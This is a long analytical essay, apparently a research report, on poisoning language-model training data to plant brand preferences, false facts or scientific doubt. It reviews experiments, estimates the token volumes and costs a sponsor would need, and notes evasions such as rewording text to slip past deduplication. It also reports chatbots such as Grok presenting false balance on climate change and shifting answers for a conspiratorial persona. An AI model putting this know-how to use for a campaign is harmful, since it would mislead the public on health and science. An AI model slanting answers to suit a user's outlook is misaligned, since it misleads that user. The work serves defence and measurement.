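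Graf and colleagues tried lower doses. They trained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, using about 40 tokens per parameter. Each poisoned model received text favouring one brand over a rival: Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus, or Pfizer over Moderna. The researchers wrote 60 questions with answers for each pair, planted 40 of them repeatedly, and kept 20 to test the model. They measured how often the model gave a higher probability to an answer favouring the planted brand than to the same answer with the names swapped. Clean models scored between 51 and 57 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from a model with no preference.

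The table lists their results for planted text formatted as a chat, ordered by the approximate number of planted tokens. The shifts are in percentage points, compared with a clean model of the same size.

| Planted tokens | Parameters | Poison rate | Shift before post-training | Shift after post-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26,000 | 65M | 0.001% | +3.0 | +1.8 |
| 60,000 | 150M | 0.001% | +4.7 | +3.1 |
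| 104,000 | 260M | 0.001% | +6.5 | +4.2 |
| 260,000 | 65M | 0.01% | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 284,000 | 709M | 0.001% | +11.1 | +1.5 |
| 520,000 | 1.3B | 0.001% | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 600,000 | 150M | 0.01% | +16.0 | +5.3 |
| 1.0 million | 260M | 0.01% | +15.1 | +2.9 |
| 2.6 million | 65M | 0.1% | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 2.8 million | 709M | 0.01% | +17.6 | +2.7 |
| 5.2 million | 1.3B | 0.01% | +18.7 | +3.3 |
| 6.0 million | 150M | 0.1% | +20.1 | +5.6 |
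| 10 million | 260M | 0.1% | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 28 million | 709M | 0.1% | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 52 million | 1.3B | 0.1% | +19.0 | +2.6 |

At a poison rate of 0.001 percent, the shift before post-training grows from 3.0 points in the smallest model to 11.2 in the largest. The larger models also had larger corpora, so the same rate gave the largest one 20 times as many planted tokens as the smallest. The difference in shift therefore doesn't by itself show that larger models are more suggestible. The shifts rise fairly steadily with the number of planted tokens, then level off near 20 points.

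Before post-training, the number of planted tokens predicts the shift much better than the poison rate does. The 65M model at a poison rate of 0.01 percent and the 709M model at 0.001 percent trained on similar amounts of planted text, and they shifted by 9.5 and 11.1 points despite the tenfold difference in rate. The rate may also have had some effect, since the 150M model shifted by 16.0 points on 600,000 planted tokens, while the 1.3B model shifted by only 11.2 on 520,000.

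### How much post-training removes

Graf and colleagues then trained each model on example conversations about safety and general chat that contained no planted text. This removed most of the effect, and more of it in larger models. At the highest poison rate, the 65M model kept about 40 percent of its shift and the 1.3B model kept 14 percent. At the lowest rate, the 1.3B model kept about a fifth of its shift, which fell from 11.2 points to 2.3.

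The shift that remains in the largest model after post-training is hard to tell from noise. It grew only from 2.3 to 2.6 points when the share of planted text rose a hundredfold, from 0.001 to 0.1 percent. Each score is also based on just 20 test questions for each of three brand pairs.

Most of what a campaign publishes would not look like a chat, and text that looked less like one had less lasting effect on the larger models. The researchers repeated the 0.1 percent runs with the labels "User" and "Assistant" removed. Before post-training, the 1.3B model shifted by 18.2 points, about as much as with the labels. After post-training, the shift was −0.3 points, and in the 709M model it was +0.1. The smallest model kept a shift of 9.0 points from the unlabelled text, more than the 7.4 it kept from the labelled chats. The unlabelled text was still a question followed by its answer, so a front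 group's article would look even less like a chat.

This is the most encouraging result for developers in any of these experiments, but it may not hold for the models people use. Zhang and colleagues found that a preference survived in a 7-billion-parameter model after training on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. Graf's trend implies that almost none of it would remain at that size. The amount of planted text does not explain the difference, since Zhang used about a million tokens per comparison, which is in the middle of Graf's range. The reason could be that the two teams used different post-training data, or that Zhang's 7B model had a short pretraining for its size, at about 14 tokens per parameter. Commercial developers also do far more post-training than either team did, which might remove more of the effect.

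It is also unclear what post-training removes. The example conversations were not chosen to correct anything about Citroen or Boeing, so they may have changed how the model answers questions without undoing what it had learned. Graf and colleagues tested only direct comparisons, which Tian and Rizoiu's corrected model passed while still failing at the card game.

### False facts and vaccine articles

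In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) gave finished models more pretraining instead of training new ones. Developers use this method, called continual pretraining, to update a model. The study used four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The new corpus covered only 52 simple facts, in the styles of news stories, encyclopedia entries, forum posts, social media and academic prose. Some passages stated the fact correctly, while others gave a plausible wrong answer, such as that hockey players hit a ball instead of a puck.

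When 10 percent of the passages were false, the models preferred the wrong answer 5 to 9 percent of the time. This rose to 27 to 33 percent when half the passages were false, and to above 55 percent when at least 90 percent were. The paper's abstract gives "over 55%" for the whole range from 50 to 100 percent, which greatly overstates the effect of an even split. The share of ambiguous answers barely changed, so the false text mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones rather than making the models' answers less definite.

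No campaign could supply 10 percent of a training corpus, but it might well supply 10 percent of the text on one question, and this experiment is informative about that second case. Surprisingly, the models' answers shifted more on concrete, common facts than on specialised ones, although their original training must have covered the common facts more thoroughly. Heavy coverage in earlier training may therefore give little protection if a later update contains mostly false text. But the treatment was drastic. The models became much worse at commonsense reasoning, and after long training they fell into repetitive loops when asked to justify their wrong answers. A developer would probably notice such damage before releasing the model.

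In the experiment closest to a doubt campaign, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, Alber and colleagues planted false articles about vaccines in the Pile, which includes a great deal of reliable medical text. According to Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*, they used AI to write 150,000 medical articles within 24 hours. They needed 2,000 articles to replace one million of 100 billion training tokens, or 0.001 percent, with vaccine misinformation. Harmful content in the model's output rose by 4.8 percent.

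The effect is modest, but the planted text was ordinary prose on a subject that many accurate sources cover. The poisoned models also did as well as before on standard language benchmarks, so a developer relying on those tests would have missed the attack. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) models how a language model's overall quality declines as the poison rate rises, but a campaign can shift one answer without lowering overall quality.

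Alber and colleagues also built a defence, which *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes. It checks the model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, and 81.3 percent of the answers it flagged were harmful. It doesn't require finding the planted articles or retraining the model.

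The screen would probably be much less effective against doubt. It can check a model's claim that a vaccine causes a disease by looking for that relationship in the database. But an answer stating that the evidence on the additive is mixed and more research is needed may not assert any relationship to look up.

### Half a million tokens or 150 million

The size of the campaign needed depends on whether the number of planted tokens matters or their share of the training data. The dose that moved the 1.3B model by 11.2 points before post-training was about 520,000 tokens, or 0.001 percent of a 52-billion-token corpus. If the number matters, about the same amount would be enough for a commercial model trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the share matters, the campaign would need 150 million tokens, about 300 times as many.

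The Hanover Institute's first nine days of reports come to roughly 750,000 tokens. If all of them entered the corpus, they would exceed the smaller figure, but reaching the larger one, 150 million tokens, would take about five years at the same pace. A site network can produce that volume much faster. The Pravda network's 3.6 million articles in 2024 would total 150 million tokens at only 42 tokens each, although curation would discard most of them. Curation can also increase the share of high-quality pages in the training data. A developer who repeated the best pages seven times, as in the Olmo team's worked example, would turn 21 million planted tokens on those pages into about 150 million.

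Posting comments is a poor way to plant text, whether a campaign needs 520,000 tokens or 150 million. With an inclusion probability of 0.13 percent, planting 520,000 tokens would require trying to comment on about 8 million pages. That is at least eight times the 100,000 to 1 million pages that Graf and colleagues judged automated commenting could reach. Planting 150 million tokens would require trying 2.3 billion pages, more than Common Crawl's entire August 2026 crawl.

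The right reading probably depends on the question the campaign is trying to influence. Suppose one token in every million in a corpus belongs to accurate text saying that the additive causes cancer. A corpus of 52 billion tokens would contain 52,000 of these tokens, and a campaign that planted 520,000 of its own would have written 91 percent of the text on the question. A corpus of 15 trillion would contain 15 million accurate tokens, and the same campaign would have written 3 percent. It would need to plant 150 million tokens to get back to 91 percent.

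Now suppose the campaign writes about whether one rat study used contaminated feed, and both corpora contain the same 5,000 tokens of accurate text on this question. The 520,000 planted tokens would be 99 percent of the text on the question in either corpus. In a data void like this, a fixed amount of planted text is enough regardless of corpus size, but on a well-covered question the campaign has to plant more as others write more.

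The brand experiments may not show whether the number of planted tokens matters or their share of the corpus. Before post-training, the number predicted the shift well, which appears to favour the count. But few web pages compare Citroen with Renault on rural roads, so the experiment may have taken place inside a data void, with planted text making up most of the text on that question in every run. Model size is another complication, because larger models learn more from each example, as Souly and colleagues point out. This could offset the dilution from a larger corpus and make it look as if only the count mattered.

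Churina's results suggest that the share of false text matters more than the amount, because similar amounts seem to have had less effect when mixed with accurate text. When all the passages were false, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps. The paper equates this with 100,000 tokens, but its batch size implies about a million. When 10 percent were false, the models had trained on roughly 1.2 million tokens of false text by the end, yet they preferred the wrong answer in fewer than one case in ten. The comparison is rough, because "visible" is not a measurement and the two totals come from different points in training.

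The vaccine articles and Zhang's false comparisons are consistent with both readings, because each amounted to about a million tokens in a corpus of 100 billion and nobody repeated the experiment with the same planted text in a larger corpus. They are still evidence that a well-covered subject is not immune. For a finding as widely discussed as the link between smoking and lung cancer, the share reading seems more likely, and the larger estimate is the safer one to plan around. For narrow technical objections, half a million tokens could be enough, at least before post-training.

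### From car brands to cancer

Planting a brand preference resembles a doubt campaign in some ways. The planted text has no trigger, a company might pay for it, and the test questions differ from the planted ones. Choosing between Pfizer and Moderna even involves a medical judgement. But a model has no strong reason to prefer Citroen or Renault, so it starts near 50 percent and a small push is enough to shift it. By contrast, a model asked about a settled scientific finding starts close to certainty.

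Moving from 52.5 to 63.7 percent multiplies the odds in favour of the planted brand by about 1.6. If a model supports a scientific finding 95 percent of the time, the odds are 19 to 1. Dividing those odds by 1.6 leaves about 12 to 1, so the model would still support the finding 92 percent of the time. With the smaller shift that remained after post-training, it would do so more than 94 percent of the time. These figures are only illustrations, because nobody has shown that planted text changes odds by a constant factor. But they suggest that the 11.2-point shift would be considerably smaller on a question where the model is already confident.

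Brand tests also force the model to choose between two answers, but a doubt campaign could succeed without making the model prefer the statement that the additive is safe. Zhang's factual comparisons are a better stand-in because they have a known right answer, but they too allow only two answers. In synthetic document finetuning, researchers train a finished model on invented documents that all support one claim. These experiments can test scientific conclusions more directly.

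Another problem is that the brand experiments repeated the same text many times. The 520,000 planted tokens came from 40 examples of about 50 tokens each, so each example appeared about 260 times. Graf and colleagues removed only whole duplicate documents in their study of comments, but some developers also remove repeated passages within documents. If a developer kept only one copy of each example, the dose would fall from 520,000 tokens to about 2,000, less than a tenth of the smallest dose in the table.

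A 38-word comment might be too short for the tool to notice, and a campaign could avoid the problem by having a language model write 10,000 different versions. Varied versions might even work better than exact copies, because the levelling off near 20 points could reflect how little 40 examples can teach, however often a model trains on them. But exact repetition may have produced much of the effect, and varied articles might be weaker. The vaccine study suggests that varied articles can work, though its measure of harm isn't comparable with a brand preference.

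An experiment to settle the matter would use an invented additive, so that the researchers wrote every document about it and knew exactly how much text was on each side. They would plant 500,000 tokens of differently worded articles casting doubt on the additive's link to cancer, and train models of one size on corpora of 26, 52, 104 and 208 billion tokens. The amount of accurate text about the additive would stay fixed in one set of runs and grow in proportion to the corpus in another.

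If only the amount of planted text matters, the shift should be the same in every run. If its share of the whole corpus matters, the shift should shrink as the corpus grows in both sets of runs. If its share of the text on the question matters, the shift should shrink only in the set where the accurate text grows too. The researchers would have to give each model full post-training, ask it open questions about how strong the evidence is, and repeat the test with a real, heavily covered finding. Souly and colleagues already did part of this for their gibberish backdoor by training models of the same size on half and double the usual amount of text. The computing time should not be prohibitive, since Graf's 1.3B model took about nine hours to train on four nodes of Nvidia H100 chips.

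## Which claims take hold, and why doubt may be easier to plant than falsehood

Synthetic document finetuning lets researchers plant claims that conflict with what a model has already learned. One language model generates thousands of documents that present a false claim as true, and the researchers finetune a second, already trained model on them. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) planted 24 false facts this way and tested how firmly these took hold.

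### Forty thousand documents about one false fact

The researchers chose facts from four classes, which differed in how plausible they would seem to the model beforehand.

| Class of fact | Example | Did it hold when challenged? | Could a probe tell it from a true fact? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ended | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Yes | No |
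| Event before the training data ended | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Yes | In two of five cases |
| Subtle technical falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Mostly | Yes |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Yes |

For each fact, the researchers described a world in which it was true, including its background and consequences. A language model then proposed kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news stories, textbooks and academic papers, and wrote and revised 40,000 documents of these kinds. In most of the experiments, the researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages. The web pages made the model less likely to bring up the fact in unrelated conversations.

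One planted fact was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see whether the model would apply it, the researchers asked for code to run a smart oven, advice on safety in commercial bakeries, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget. In tests like these, the models generally reasoned from the planted fact without being reminded of it, though less reliably when the fact was egregiously false.

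The researchers then challenged the models in three ways. They told a model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles, asked it to find the error in a passage that repeated the false fact, and had another model argue with it for four turns. Most of the planted facts survived, and giving a model more time to reason made almost no difference. The egregious facts held up less well. A model trained on a false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to critique a passage that stated it.

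The last column of the table comes from linear probes, simple classifiers that use the numbers inside a model while it processes a statement. The researchers trained them to find any consistent difference between planted falsehoods and true statements. The probes detected the less plausible falsehoods but missed most of the plausible ones.

It is debatable whether any of this amounts to belief. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model finetuned this way may be playing a role, or may assert the false claim only in some contexts. Slocum and colleagues have some evidence against role-play. When they told an ordinary model to pretend that a false claim was true, it gave the false answer to plain questions but was much less likely to maintain it when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The finetuned models mostly kept to the false answer even then.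 The distinction hardly matters to someone who asks whether an additive is dangerous, because the answer is wrong in both cases.

The more important limitation is that the training was concentrated, with half of the documents about a single fact. Those documents contained about 500 tokens each, or 20 million in total, which would be 0.0003 percent of a corpus the size of Olmo 3's. The finetuning also came after post-training, so no later training could weaken its effect. A sponsor therefore couldn't use these experiments to work out how many articles to publish. They are better evidence about which claims and documents work best, because every fact received the same treatment, though nobody has checked whether the same ranking holds in pretraining.

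Such narrow training can also damage a model. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that models finetuned on one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones. This damage could explain some of the firmness that Slocum and colleagues measured.

### Which documents worked

Slocum and colleagues varied the number of documents from 500 to 40,000. The models typically began to favour the false fact between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens, though the egregious facts needed more. Generating all 40,000 documents cost about $80 per fact with a small commercial model and $16 with a cheaper one. At the higher price, 2,000 to 10,000 documents would cost $4 to $20. A company could easily afford to generate the text, but getting it into a corpus would be hard.

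More plausible facts generally took hold better. Before finetuning, the researchers measured the probability the model gave to the false answer in multiple-choice questions. On most tests, this probability accounted for nearly 60 percent of the variation in how well the 24 facts took hold. The model's own ratings of each fact's plausibility, from 1 to 10, predicted the results less well.

The content of the documents mattered too. The researchers started with a poor set of documents that contradicted the invented world in places, supported the false fact only vaguely, and still had placeholders such as "[Name Here]". Removing the contradictions or stating the claim more directly made the models adopt the fact more readily, while making the documents more realistic helped much less.

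The apparent credibility of the sources made no clear difference. The researchers tested this because earlier work suggested that models can learn during training to give more weight to reliable-looking sources. They rewrote the documents to cite famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and the results were about the same. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

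With the total fixed at 40,000 documents, a wider range of document types made the models much better at applying the fact to related subjects, but made little difference to how they answered direct questions about it. When the researchers trained for the same number of steps on fewer documents, so each was repeated more often, the plausible facts took hold just as well, while one egregious fact fell from 80 to 50 percent on the main test. The heavy repetition in the brand experiments therefore seems less of a flaw, at least for plausible claims.

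The researchers also added a line to the top of every document warning that someone had inserted it to make language models believe something false. This weakened the model's belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on its belief in the plausible ones. When asked, the model easily recognised that the documents were untrustworthy, so a model can evidently learn from a document even when it is able to identify it as unreliable.

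### Repetition against reputation

Source credibility does matter when a claim appears in a model's prompt. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about one detail of an invented person, building or event. They labelled each table with an invented source and measured how the labels changed the probability of each answer. Eleven of the models favoured both government agencies and newspapers over named individuals and social media users. All 13 favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media accounts with more followers.

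The researchers then showed the models the social media table twice, verbatim and under the same username, against one table from a government agency. Every model now favoured the social media version. But when a single copy of the table appeared under two usernames, the models mostly kept to the government's version. Repeating the text therefore swayed the models more than attributing it to a second user. Telling the models to ignore repetition reduced the effect but didn't remove it, and further training of one small model cut it by up to 79 percent.

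These tests concern text in the prompt, so they apply most directly to retrieval. They suggest that several front-group pages in a set of search results could outweigh one page from a regulator. But the facts were invented and the two versions were equally plausible, so the study does not show that repetition would override something the model had already learned. It also provides no direct evidence about training.

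In Sutradhar and Roger's experiments, an ordinary model that went along with a false fact in its prompt almost always said where the fact had come from. A model finetuned on the fact presented it as its own knowledge and held to it better when a user pushed back. Planted text that a model is trained on may be less likely to work than text in its prompt, but when it does work, the reader has no source to check.

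### How one review becomes hundreds of documents

Even if a famous name makes no difference in training, it can attract citations, as the ghostwritten glyphosate review of 2000 did. ScienceAlert reports that Oreskes found it cited in more than 800 academic papers and dozens of government documents. Where these documents repeated the review's conclusion, Monsanto got the same claim, without having to write it again, from different authors, in different words and for different readers. That combination of consistency and variety worked best in the finetuning experiments.

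Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* (2025) reports that the Canadian Forest Service cited the review in 2011 to answer a question about whether glyphosate causes cancer, and told readers that such reviews were the "most credible and reliable sources of information". The article also reports that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and New Zealand's health service cited the review without any caveat even after the emails came out in 2017.

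Three English Wikipedia articles still cited the review in December 2024. Some editors had tried to remove it or add a note about the ghostwriting, but others generally reversed their changes, arguing that Wikipedia's rules for medical sources gave no grounds for removal unless later reviews had criticised the paper's methods or findings. Kaurov and Oreskes call this a troubling idea of neutrality. Wikipedia's volunteer newspaper reviewed their study in *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?* (e_mln_e and Bayer, 2025), which defends the rule because it also keeps unfounded scares out of articles on other health topics. That is a good reason to keep the rule, but it doesn't help a reader who takes the citation as evidence of independent support, or a training program that treats it that way.

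Kaurov and Oreskes traced citations but did not measure what any model learned. Some citing papers may mention the review only in passing or disagree with it. A chatbot that calls glyphosate safe could also have learned that from the regulators who examined the original data.

An experiment with an invented disease did look at chatbots' answers. According to Smithsonian Magazine, University of Gothenburg researcher Almira Osmanovic Thunström and her team published two blog posts and two preprints in early 2024 about "bixonimania", a discolouration of the eyelids supposedly linked to screens. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that when she described the symptoms, chatbots first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies. They suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned long hours at a screen.

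The preprints were full of warnings. One stated that the entire paper was made up, and the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. The chatbots still used the preprints, and other researchers cited the condition as real in a peer-reviewed journal. Osmanovic Thunström thinks the journal citation made the chatbots treat the disease as more credible.

She says the experiment shows how text passes through Common Crawl into training. But she also says that the systems picked up her text "immediately", which fits web search better than training, and she notes that chatbots are connected to the internet. The experiment is best understood as a data void that she created herself, because nobody else had written about bixonimania and her four short texts were the only sources on it.

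### Why doubt might be the easier target

None of these experiments involved planting doubt about a settled finding, so the argument that doubt is easier to plant than falsehood is an inference, based mainly on their results about plausibility. "Researchers disagree about the size of the risk" is true of many chemicals, so a model is likely to give it a much higher starting probability than "the additive is harmless". If plausibility affects doubt the same way it affected the 24 false facts, the claim that researchers disagree should take hold more easily.

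A doubt campaign also doesn't have to change a model's estimate as much as a campaign to plant a falsehood does. Suppose a model puts the chance that the additive causes cancer at 95 percent, or odds of 19 to 1. To make the model rate the additive as probably safe, a campaign would have to cut those odds by a factor of more than 19. Cutting them by a factor of 4.75 would lower the estimate to 80 percent. That might be enough for the model to describe the evidence as suggestive rather than strong, which could satisfy the manufacturer.

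The campaign could do this without publishing a false sentence. Suppose 32 of 40 studies of the additive found a link with cancer and eight did not, and the corpus contains ten documents about each study. One document in five then describes a study that found no link. If the manufacturer pays for another 240 accurate articles about those eight studies, each side has 320 documents. A fact-checker would find no errors in the articles, but a model that learned from how often each result appears would treat the evidence as evenly divided.

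A doubt campaign also doesn't need a single coherent story. In one article it could argue that the human studies were too small to prove anything, and in another that they were so large that trivial differences looked important. These criticisms conflict, but both support the conclusion that the evidence is weak. Slocum and colleagues found that documents had less effect when they contradicted each other, but the documents in a doubt campaign may only need to agree on the conclusion.

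### Why it might not be

Doubt about well-established findings is not very plausible either. The link between smoking and lung cancer appears as accepted fact in medical textbooks, on cigarette packets, and in insurance forms, court rulings and obituaries. To a model trained on all this, the claim that scientists are still unsure might be closer in plausibility to the false law of gravity than to the false story about a golfer.

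In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found some support for this. They selected questions that a model answered correctly in all 30 attempts, then asked it about related facts. For a question about a mathematician's job, for example, these might cover the rest of that person's career. The researchers then tried to mislead the model with wrong answers and distracting discussion from simulated peers. One model's accuracy fell by 16.0 percentage points on the questions whose related facts it knew best, and by 25.7 points on those whose related facts it knew worst. The other models showed a similar gap.

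The protection was only partial. In a pilot test on 995 such questions, misleading context reduced another model's accuracy from 100 to 33.8 percent, so a model can answer correctly every time and still be easy to mislead. Like *Whose Facts Win?*, this study changed the prompt, not the training data. Knowing many related facts would plausibly also help a model resist planted training text, but this has not been tested.

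Doubt may also be harder to teach because it is vague. Slocum and colleagues got better results when their documents stated the false claim directly. An article that only raises questions, and leaves readers to conclude that the science is unsettled, resembles their weaker documents. A campaign could avoid this problem by stating in each article that the evidence is inconclusive, but a reader or a filter could then check that claim against the views of expert bodies.

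A model given conflicting information may not give more uncertain answers. When Churina and colleagues mixed true and false passages, the share of ambiguous answers hardly changed. In one of Schuster's tests, 13 models could choose "Can't be answered" when two unlabelled tables disagreed. That was the sensible response, but eight of them gave it an average probability below 10 percent. If a campaign publishes opposing claims to make a model hedge, the model might just pick the better-supported side.

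These objections seem decisive for smoking, and a campaign there would probably waste its money. They are much weaker for the additive with 40 studies, because few other documents depend on it being dangerous and a model has little related knowledge that would conflict with the doubt.

### Where a campaign would have most leverage

New chemicals look like the best opportunity for a doubt campaign, though no study has tested this. The closest comparison is Slocum's false claims about events after the model's training data ended. These claims took hold firmly, and the probes did not distinguish them from true ones. Nothing in the model's earlier training data contradicted them. Similarly, when a company launches a chemical, most of the text about its safety may come from the company itself.

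At that stage, an article saying that the evidence of harm is limited may also be accurate. When independent studies later find a risk, the old articles are still online, and none of the filtering steps in Olmo 3 removes a page because newer evidence has made it outdated. A company could therefore publish many honest, cautious articles early and benefit from them for years, much as the tobacco companies kept using the uncertainty of 1954.

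Narrow technical questions offer a similar advantage on older subjects. A sponsor who can't change a model's answer about whether an additive causes cancer might still influence its answer about whether results in rats apply to people, or whether there is a safe dose. These answers matter because regulators and courts often argue over such details. The sponsor would be counting on the model to extend that doubt to the broader question. Slocum's models applied planted facts to related subjects, but the researchers did not test whether doubt about one study spreads to a whole field.

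The effect of doubt campaigns in smaller languages is less clear. A sponsor could supply a noticeable share of the text in some of them, as state media does, but models also carry knowledge from one language to another. Slocum and colleagues planted false facts only in English documents, and the models gave the false answers just as often when questioned in Spanish, Russian, Arabic or Korean. If true facts carry over in the same way, a strong English literature should protect Belarusian speakers who ask about smoking. They would have less protection on a local subject that English sources have never covered, such as emissions from a particular factory. It is unknown whether text planted in a small language could also change a model's answers in English.

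### What chatbots already say about climate change

Climate change is a useful test of current chatbots because it has a very large literature and a long history of doubt campaigns. Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist who has tested AI models for years, finds that ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini echo the scientific consensus, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points*. This fits the view that decades of industry-funded doubt have not outweighed the rest of the training text, although post-training may also have helped.

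Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answered differently. It said that the immediacy of the threat "depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe", and a few days later that "extreme rhetoric on both sides muddies the water". A scientist could defend parts of both replies, but together they present the consensus and its opponents as equally extreme, which is the false balance a doubt campaign would want.

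The Daily Climate's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot downplays climate risks, boosting fringe views* reports that Grok's developers acknowledged adjusting it to seem more "politically neutral". That adjustment is a more likely explanation for Grok downplaying climate risks than planted text. A developer can produce in one product, deliberately or by accident, the effect that a sponsor would spend years trying to achieve by planting text on the web.

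A chatbot's answers can also depend on the user's apparent outlook. For *AI chatbots share climate conspiracies, denial and disinformation* (2025), the campaign group Global Witness tested ChatGPT, Meta AI and Grok around the UN climate talks in November 2025, using one persona with mainstream scientific views and another with conspiratorial ones. Neither persona stated its views on climate change. Grok told the conspiratorial persona that the climate crisis was "long-term, uncertain & politicised" and questioned whether someone was manipulating climate data. ChatGPT recommended some climate sceptics but attached a warning, while Meta AI made similar recommendations to both personas.

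The two personas used the same products, so planted training data alone can't explain why Grok answered them differently. Training data could still have supplied the talking points that the personalisation brought out. A group that campaigns on climate change chose the quoted answers, so they are better evidence that such answers occur than of how often they do.

### How to measure a shift towards doubt

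In Slocum's main test, a second model judged whether each answer agreed with the true fact or the planted one. The researchers discarded ambiguous answers, which are the kind a doubt campaign would try to produce.

A simple alternative is to ask for a probability. A tester could switch off search, ask a model in many wordings how likely it is that the additive causes cancer, and compare the average answer with the judgement of an expert panel. Repeating this with each new release would show whether the average was drifting. With open models, the tester can also read the probabilities of the answers directly, as Schuster and colleagues did, and swap the order of the options to cancel out any bias towards the first one.

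A model's reports about its own judgements do not always match its behaviour. When Schuster and colleagues asked models directly which of two sources was more credible, the answers significantly contradicted the models' behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons. A model could likewise keep giving an estimate of 95 percent while its ordinary answers became more evasive.

Testers should therefore score ordinary answers for hedging phrases such as "some studies suggest" and "more research is needed". A raw count would include justified caution, so they would also need comparison questions on smoking, where the science is settled, and on the long-term effects of vaping, where it is still open. If hedging increases only on the additive, something specific to the additive has changed. If it increases on all three, the developer has probably just made the assistant more cautious.

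False balance needs a separate measure, because an answer can present two sides without any hedging. For the additive with 40 studies, a fifth of the results found no link. An answer that describes two studies on each side gives those results half of the space, 30 percentage points more than their share of the studies. Counting studies is a crude measure, since one large, careful trial can deserve more attention than ten poor ones, so experts would have to set the proper weights. Researchers could study selection by adapting Xu's experiments, in some of which every misleading statement was true. If the right answer was Newton, for example, the context contained accurate facts about Leibniz. Researchers could train models on accurate but one-sided accounts of the additive and measure how far the balance of the answers moved.

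Slocum's practical tasks could reveal doubt that these measures would all miss. Without mentioning cancer, a tester could ask the model to write a purchasing policy for a nursery kitchen and see whether the model still tells the cook to avoid the additive.

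## Which filters would stop which campaign

A developer can remove planted text at several points between the crawl and the finished corpus. Most of the filters serve other purposes, such as removing spam, and each checks a different feature of a page. Nobody has tested these filters against a real doubt campaign, so the ratings in this table are judgements based on the evidence below.

| Filter | What it looks at | Site network | Front-group campaign | Literature campaign |
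|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain blocklist | Web address | Strong once someone identifies the sites | Works if the developer is willing to list the group | Almost useless |
| Deduplication | Repeated wording | Removes copies but not rewritten versions | Little effect | Little effect |
| Quality classifier | Style and format | Removes crude pages | May help the campaign | May help the campaign |
| Separate treatment of comments | Who can post on the page | Strong against comments, no effect on owned sites | No effect | No effect |
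| Detection of coordination | Ownership, timing, shared arguments | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Limit per owner | Amount of text from one source | Strong if the owner is known | Partial | Weak |
| Claim-checking | What the text asserts | Catches falsehoods, misses most doubt | Misses most doubt | Misses most doubt |

### Blocklists and deduplication

A blocklist is a list of web addresses to discard. Olmo 3's list covers spam and adult sites, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* blocks domains known to be malicious. Adding the Pravda network's 150 or so sites would take almost no work. A blocklist also works on old crawls, so a developer who learns about a network in 2026 can still exclude pages that Common Crawl saved in 2023 from the next corpus.

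But someone has to identify the sites first, and a campaign can register a new domain for about ten dollars a year. Ready-made ratings such as *CRED-1* (2026), an open dataset of domain credibility, could save developers some work. Trusting sites because they are popular is a poor shortcut, since Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues found 15 misinformation sites among the 10,000 most popular domains.

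Blocking the think tank that published the additive article is a harder decision, because it may also publish honest work on tax or trade and could reasonably complain of censorship. A blocklist is useless against a literature campaign, since blocking *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* over one ghostwritten review would remove decades of legitimate toxicology. A developer could block retracted papers individually, but the glyphosate review was retracted only 25 years after it was published.

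Deduplication removes copies wherever they appear. To find near-copies, software breaks each document into short overlapping sequences of words and calculates what share of the sequences two documents have in common. Suppose two articles have 400 sequences each and share 350. Together they contain 450 different sequences, so their similarity is 350/450, or 78 percent. That exceeds the 75 percent threshold the Olmo team used for academic PDFs, so one article would be removed. If one article were reworded so that they shared only 40 sequences, their similarity would be 5 percent and both would stay.

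The Olmo team also filtered out repeated passages in web pages. Ettinger and colleagues describe software that removes repeats of any passage of at least 500 bytes, or roughly 80 words, and keeps at least one copy. A sponsor that pastes the same long paragraph into forty otherwise different articles would lose most of the copies. The filter does little harm to honest publishers, but a sponsor could evade it by having a language model reword the paragraph for a few cents.

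### What a quality score measures

Many developers train their quality classifiers as the Olmo team did, to tell a small reference set of good examples from ordinary web text. For FineWeb-Edu, a filtered version of FineWeb, a large language model instead graded sample pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and a much smaller model learned to imitate the grades, because running the large one over the whole web would have cost too much. Developers commonly keep pages that score at least 3. FineWeb-Edu's classifier and the one from DCLM are still in use. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (October 2026) builds new filters for other languages from them.

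The worry is that polished advocacy scores well because it resembles the good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half right. An ideal classifier of the kind used for Olmo 3 would give a document the score

R / (R + W)

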